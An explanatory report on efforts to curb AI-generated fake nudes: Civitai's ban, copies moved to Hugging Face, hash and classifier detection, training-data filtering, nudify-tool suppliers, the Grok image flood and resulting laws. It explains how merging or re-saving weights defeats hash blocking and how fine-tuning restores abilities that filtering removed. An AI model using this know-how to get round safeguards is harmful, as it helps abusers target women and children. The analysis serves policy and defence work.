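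On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, including pictures of fully clothed people and fan art of actors in film roles. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which the president had signed that week. The American law may have influenced the payment companies, but its removal duty was still a year away, so the threat to Civitai's income was more likely the immediate cause.

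Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users on the chat service Discord had already begun saving other people's models, and some shared software that copied them to Hugging Face in batches. A 404 Media reporter found the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

The Hugging Face pages had generic titles, so a celebrity who searched there for her own name would find nothing to report. But people who knew about the archive could still download a model of her through a separate website the archivists had built. Anyone could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai link or its SHA256 hash (an exact hash of the file), and the site would display sample pictures and a link to the copy.

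The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of the models Civitai deleted. This is the minimum that survived, since the count excludes files on people's own computers and on other sites. Many users moved their models to a rival, Tensor.Art, which had announced its own restrictions by July 2025, also because of payment companies.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about how it would moderate the copies. Its rules are open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues cite a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media, however, found nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people.

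It is hard to tell how well the ban has held. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face that found more than 29,000 models under terms often associated with sexual fakes. But the terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many lawful models.

### Removing code, a base model and a dataset

GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, faced this problem before Civitai existed. In June 2019 an anonymous developer withdrew DeepNude, an early nudify app, within days of its first press coverage. Others posted versions of its code on GitHub, which removed several of them that July, but the code survived elsewhere. In 2020 the security company Sensity reported on a Telegram bot that apparently used a version of DeepNude and had produced fake nudes of about 100,000 women. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also cites a 2023 complaint from an American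 campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, that GitHub had been hosting code for making intimate fakes.

A developer had no more success withdrawing its own base model. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted the original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model from 2022, apparently without explaining why. Other users posted copies on the site. Around January 2025 people and automated software were still downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) describes it as the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web child abuse sites in November 2024.

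Removing a base model could in principle do far more than removing adapters one by one, because an adapter works only with a compatible base model. But that would require removing almost every copy, and by 2024 Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been spreading for nearly two years. Users could also switch to a different model. In Africa and colleagues' sample, only 4% of adapters with a known base were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while 69% were for the newer Flux family.

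The third case concerns training data. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it, then released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

Developers who use the new list are less likely to train on known abuse images. But cleaning a dataset does not change old copies or models already trained on it, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes about a similar collection. Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on parts of it. The paper also warns that reissuing a dataset could help someone with an old copy find the illegal material by comparing the two versions.

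The most reliable way to remove the influence of bad data from a model is to retrain it from scratch. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this can be prohibitively expensive, and that whoever discovers the problem may be unable to persuade the original developer to do it.

Even retraining might not remove a model's ability to generate illegal images, because models can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues tested this with harmless pictures, training a model on blonde people and on people in glasses, but not on blonde people in glasses. The model could still generate that combination. A model that has learned about children and about adult pornography might combine those similarly, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

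### Could sites block model files by hash?

Some companies already block known models that generate child abuse images. Thorn (2025) reports that Civitai uses a database of hashes to block re-uploads of removed models, and that Invoke, which makes image-generation software, blocks models on a list that Thorn supplies. By October 2024 Civitai said it had prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images, but it did not say how many were stopped by hash matching.

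The same method could have stopped many of the uploads to Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the SHA256 hash of each deleted model, and the archive used those hashes to direct people to the copies, so many of the copies were probably identical to the originals. If so, Hugging Face could have found them by comparing its files' hashes with the list, which would have been much easier than judging thousands of vaguely named adapters one at a time.

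But exact matching works only until someone changes the file. Even saving an adapter at a lower numerical precision gives it a new hash. Merging changes it more thoroughly. Suppose one number in a banned model is 0.50 and the corresponding number in another model is 0.30. A merge that takes 60% of the first model and 40% of the second gives

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The software does this for every pair of numbers. The new file may still be able to generate the banned subject, but its hash won't match either original's.

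A site that blocks an adapter of an actress by its hash also won't catch a retrained version. Training usually starts an adapter from partly random numbers and uses the pictures in a random order, so training twice on the same photographs produces two files with different hashes.

A perceptual hash solves a similar problem for edited pictures, but Mai and colleagues know of no equivalent for models of a particular person. Researchers have made more progress in tracing which models were built from others. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and research cited in *modelDNA* (2026) found that more than 60% of models on the site don't document what they were built from. *modelDNA* describes a fingerprint, made from samples of a model's weights, that can also reveal the proportions in which models were merged. This could help a site find models derived from a banned one,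 but not an adapter that someone has trained from scratch.

Africa and colleagues tried to identify what an adapter depicts from its weights alone. For each layer, they calculated the main direction in which the adapter changes the model's output, then trained a simple classifier on those directions. They used adapters trained on ordinary faces, with age as a legal substitute for abuse material. The classifier scored 0.993 at separating children, youths and adults, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding noise to the weights or saving them at lower precision hardly affected the result.

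The classifier also made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters unrelated to age. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%, or roughly 300 false alarms among 63,288 adapters. Reviewers could handle that number if they could look at what each adapter produces, but generating test pictures from child abuse models may itself be a crime. No one has shown that the method works on real abuse models, and Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to evade it.

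Determining whether an adapter was made to depict a particular woman is harder still. A site could generate images with a suspicious adapter and compare them with her photograph, but Mai and colleagues warn that this could create new intimate images of her. The adapter might also contain nothing sexual, because a user can combine one trained on clothed photographs of her with another that adds nudity. Wagner and Cetinic found a nudify adapter among the 30 most popular on Civitai, with 363,060 downloads. A ban on real people's likenesses wouldn't cover that adapter.

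### Does removal still reduce use?

The case for removing models from large sites is that most people take what is easy to find. Visitors to Civitai could browse celebrities, look at sample pictures and quickly download a model. After the ban, they had to know about the archive or train an adapter themselves. In the Polish book trial, takedown notices also made illegal copies slower and harder to find but did not eliminate them.

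The supply of models was also fairly concentrated. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, and one had uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts could reduce the number of new models, at least until those users opened new accounts or moved to another site. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the site's ban on content depicting real people to significantly hamper the making of sexual fakes, "at least temporarily".

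But replacing a deleted adapter takes little effort. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials and model descriptions suggesting that someone could train one with 20 pictures of a person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Those requirements probably deter a casual user more than someone like Ron, who spent months making fakes of one woman.

Removal from these sites also does little for most private victims. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people depicted by Civitai's adapters. Actors were the largest group, though the method could recognise only people with a public record. A boy targeting a classmate is unlikely to find a ready-made adapter of her online, so he would have to make one or use a nudify tool that needs only a photograph. Mai and colleagues cite a study of 4chan in which 55.8% of the people targeted for fake nudes were not celebrities, compared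 with 4.7% in earlier research.

Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer fakes after Civitai's ban. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted posts on other sites until about four months after the ban, and their counts show no sign of a fall. This is weak evidence that the ban didn't work, because users could still run models they had saved, and posting might have grown even faster without the ban.

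Wagner and Cetinic's list would allow a better test. Researchers could compare women whose likeness models reappeared on Hugging Face with women whose models did not, counting new fakes of each group before and after the May 2025 ban. The archivists probably saved the most popular models first, so the researchers would have to match women who had attracted similar numbers of fakes before the ban.

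## What can limit misuse once model weights are public?

Someone who has saved an open-weight image model can go on making fake nudes at home, whatever happens to the website it came from. The argument for controlling such models by some means other than takedown has three steps:

1. Takedown works when an identifiable party holds the live copy, someone can make that party act, and it acts before most of the harm has happened.
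2. A model on a private machine meets none of these conditions. Outsiders don't know who is running it, no company can switch it off, and each picture exists before anyone could complain about it.
3. Control must therefore come before the developer releases the model, at the services that package it for people who can't run it themselves, or at the sites where people share its output.

Once model weights are public, the law can still punish people who misuse the software. Since 6 February 2026, British law has prohibited creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent, according to Ofcom (2026). The ban covers images made offline, but the police will seldom learn of one unless its maker shows it to somebody, so the offence may be most useful as a deterrent.

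### Before release

A developer can try to keep a model from learning to generate nudity by leaving nude pictures out of its training data. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the new model drew human bodies badly, and about two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Many people kept using version 1.5, which the filtering did not affect and which remained popular for years.

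Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2026) tested a different filter in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*, one that removes pictures of children from the training data so that a model can't combine the concepts of children and sex. The researchers used pictures of children wearing glasses as a legal substitute for abuse images. No detector found every child in the data, and a model trained on the remaining pictures could still produce children wearing glasses after a few more attempts. Even a perfect filter failed once someone trained the finished model further on pictures of children. Filtering also made the model worse at producing harmless pictures of children.

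The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection to models that a company keeps on its own servers and none to open-weight models. "None" may be slightly too strong, because retraining takes some skill and a good graphics card, which will put off some people. But once one person restores a missing ability with an adapter, they can share the file, and others can use it without retraining the model themselves.

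Filtering has lasted longer in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. The models did not readily relearn it even when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of such text. Filtering probably lasts longer here because expertise in biology involves many separate facts, while an image model that already draws people well needs comparatively few new pictures to learn to draw them undressed.

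Developers can also add a separate program that checks each picture before the user sees it. A company can enforce that check on its own servers, but people who run the model themselves can skip it.

Another option is to withhold an ability altogether. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, but did not release it widely because of the risk of misuse. A smaller company, Coqui, had already published the weights of a voice-cloning model that needed only about six seconds of audio. Withholding a model can therefore do little once another developer has released a similar one. If no similar model is available, withholding one can give others time to prepare. For example, OpenAI urged banks to stop using customers' voices as passwords.

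It is harder to withhold a dangerous ability when that ability also makes the product good. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a better image editor. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), one improvement was that people in edited pictures looked more like themselves. People who edit holiday photos would want that, but it also makes the person in a fake nude easier to recognise.

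### The businesses behind nudify tools

Most people who want a fake nude don't need to download a model, because nudify tools generate the image for them. These tools are businesses that depend on other businesses. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, from training data to payment. The table gives figures they collected for five kinds of supplier.

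| Supplier | What it provides | Evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | A place to find and download tools | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress women or put them in minimal clothing |
| Hosting and delivery companies | A working website | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites |
| Login providers | Quick sign-in with an existing account | Google's sign-in worked on 53 of the 85 sites |
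| Advertising platforms | New customers | 34 nudify services, which relied on social media advertising, had 24 million visitors in September 2023 |
| Payment companies | Income | Nudify tools earn an estimated $36 million |

These businesses had 24 million visitors, while Civitai's models of real people had about 570,000 downloads a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a visitor may leave without making anything and a downloader may make thousands of pictures. Even so, far more people probably encounter fake nudes through a ready-made tool than through a model they run themselves.

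App stores have the most direct control, because Apple and Google review apps before listing them. The apps in the table had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that Ding and colleagues cite. The download figure overstates the number of people making nudes, because some of the apps must have had other uses. At the stores' usual commission of 15% to 30%, Apple and Google would have earned between $18 million and $35 million. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage, which suggests that their reviews had missed them or let them through.

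Blocking adverts may limit the reach of some tools. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the nudify tool CrushAI, which had repeatedly got adverts past Meta's checks. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis had reported that about 90% of visits to CrushAI's sites came from Facebook or Instagram. A tool this dependent on one company could lose most of its new customers if that company reliably rejected its adverts.

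Lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of them were offline or no longer available in California. Even so, Indicator described 2025 as another banner year for nudify tools. Former users of the closed sites could easily have found others. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of Google, Yahoo and Bing in which searches for terms such as "undress app" led to at least one working tool within the first 20 results.

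The map shows which companies are involved, but not how much losing each one would disrupt a nudify tool. A site could ask for an email address if Google blocked its sign-in, and move to a more tolerant hosting company if Amazon dropped it. Losing card payments would probably be more disruptive, since fewer customers will pay in cryptocurrency, and pressure from payment companies did change Civitai's rules. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the main card and payment companies to cut off sellers of these tools. Ding and colleagues call for research on the knock-on effects of such measures, which nobody appears to have measured for nudify tools.

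Nobody knows which models the nudify tools run on. Many probably use open-weight models, which are free and which no company can cut off. If so, releasing a model's weights also helps people who use these tools but would never install a model themselves. Nobody can recall a released model, but suppliers can still put pressure on the tools that use it.

### Grok, where one company could stop both steps

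Unlike a model with public weights, Grok runs on xAI's own servers, so users can't keep a copy. In December 2025, the same parent company owned xAI and X, the social platform where many of the fake pictures appeared. That company could have stopped people from making the fakes and deleted the ones already on X.

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added a button to X that let people edit any picture on the platform, including other users' photos. People could also reply to a photo and ask Grok's public account to change it, and the account would post the result publicly in the same thread. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images. The same day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16.

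Three days later Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and demand exploded. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. There are two main estimates of how many were sexual:

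| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Center, a campaign group that studies online hate, counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. Some of the 3 million pictures in its total must have been legal, and some people may have requested pictures of themselves. The New York Times used a narrower category and called its estimate conservative.

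The Center extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in its sample. Each image in the sample stands for about 230 of the 4.6 million total reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because the sample included so few images of children, sampling error alone means the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these images as child sexual abuse material. Many may be, but the Center's definition was broader than most legal ones.

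On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use that account to put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics, whose figures the Canadian commissioner quotes, found people in minimal attire in over half of the images it sampled from 25 December to 1 January. On 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. The total number of images had also fallen, so the number of sexual images fell more steeply than their share. The payment rule probably explains much of the change, though some users may have lost interest.

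Nobody could have done the same to Stable Diffusion. But xAI waited 11 days after learning of the problem before acting. All 1.8 million images in the New York Times estimate date from 31 December or later, so switching off image editing on 28 December would have prevented almost all of them.

Takedown achieved very little by comparison. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that, by 6 March, X had removed 126 posts as child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. If 1% of the 1.8 million images had shown Canadians, that would be 18,000 images. Many of those might not have broken X's rules, and X may have deleted others without a report, so these figures can't be used to calculate a removal rate. But they suggest that few of the images made in those days led to a successful complaint.

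xAI also had reasons not to hurry. X's head of product announced on 6 January that engagement had reached a record, though he did not mention the images. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle. And the January restrictions applied only to Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that its app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Apple later threatened to remove Grok from its store, NBC News reported in April. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found such images still on the service.

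### What regulators have found

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's pictures for sexual deepfakes without valid consent. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. Dufresne replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as part of a business. That reasoning fits Grok well, but it is weaker for an open-weight model because the developer doesn't host the model or receive the pictures people feed into it.

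Dufresne also recommended that the companies suspend the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. He had no power to order a suspension, as the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) acknowledges. The companies disputed his conclusions but agreed to send him quarterly reports and outside audits of their safeguards. He considered the case unresolved because they had not yet shown that the safeguards worked.

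Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and has reached no finding against the company. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case now concentrates on illegal content. By then, X had fixed a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without an age check.

Ofcom can't investigate how Grok's separate app and website create illegal images. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, so a picture that a chatbot makes for one person usually falls outside it. If the picture is pornographic, the service must check users' ages, which keeps children out but doesn't protect the women in the pictures. Ofcom enforced this duty in November 2025, when it fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudify site, £50,000.

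The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The case was still open in early December. The law requires the largest platforms to assess such risks every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. If the Commission accepts those omissions, other platforms could leave their image generators out of their reports too.

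### Bans on the tools themselves

Lawmakers have begun to prohibit nudify tools instead of responding to each image after it appears. The EU added a ban to its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act exempts many free, open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its prohibitions, so a developer can't avoid the ban by giving a nudify program away. The Act's duties don't generally extend to people who use AI for personal purposes, so criminal law is the greater legal risk for someone running a model at home.

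Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. The criticism is fair in Grok's case, because the Digital Services Act already covered X. It is weaker for an ordinary nudify app, which sends pictures privately to each customer and may not host any posts.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed making it a crime to possess an AI tool designed to make child abuse images. Such a law applies to files on private computers, which takedown can't remove. But it would be difficult to apply to a general image model, which people can use for abuse even though it wasn't designed for that.

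American states have mostly targeted the people who make or share the images. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly addressed technology companies or tools. Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed for, so it probably wouldn't cover Grok or Stable Diffusion. Arkansas's attorney general can sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A court might apply that law to a company that released an unfiltered open-weight model, which would give developers a reason to filter before release.

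Minnesota's ban, enacted on 7 May 2026, is stricter. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting people use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person. The law allows civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Legislators approved the ban by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

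xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment and is so broad that it could cover shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear. TechSpot reports its example of a company whose users made 100,000 such images and would owe $50 billion. That assumes the maximum penalty for every image, which a court might never impose. But a company that offers a general image editor may not want to take the chance. Grok had already changed in Minnesota before any court ruled on a longer-lasting injunction, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*.

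The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank nevertheless refused to suspend the law, because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so we can infer little from it about whether the ban will survive. The law appears to have remained on hold since.

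Even if Minnesota wins, the ban will have little effect on models that people already have. Ding and colleagues read the ban as covering mainly apps and websites, not the underlying models. A site that offered a nudify program for download might break the law, but once someone has saved the program, no company controls that copy.

### How much harm does open release add?

*Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* (Harris, 2024) argues that developers permanently lose control of a model when they release its weights. Users can remove its safety features, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 supports each of these points.

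*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that to estimate how much harm an open model's release adds, researchers need to know what people could already do with closed models and older software, and how well existing defences would cope with the rest, not just what people could do with the open model. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped part of this comparison. For fake nudes, the older software includes DeepNude, which came out three years before Stable Diffusion, and the closed models now include Grok.

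But when Kapoor and colleagues applied the comparison to intimate images, they judged that open image models added considerable risk, with no easy defence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* attributes most of the growth in AI-generated intimate images to a few open-weight models whose developers had trained them on pornography and released them with weak safeguards. It finds the same pattern starting with video.

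Harris and Kapoor and colleagues rightly point out, respectively, that release is irreversible and that the risk it adds depends on what people already have. The first good open-weight image model added a lot of risk. Another of the same quality adds much less, because anyone it would help can already use the first. A model that could make a convincing video of a private person from a single photograph would add more, if nothing like it were already public. Filtering and withholding therefore help most when an ability is new, which is also when a developer has the strongest commercial reason to release it quickly.

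A closed model is safer than an open-weight one only if its owner uses the control it has. xAI could, within days, cut the number of sexual images Grok produced, which the developer of an open-weight model could never do. But between 28 December and 8 January, that control did little to protect women whose photos were on X.
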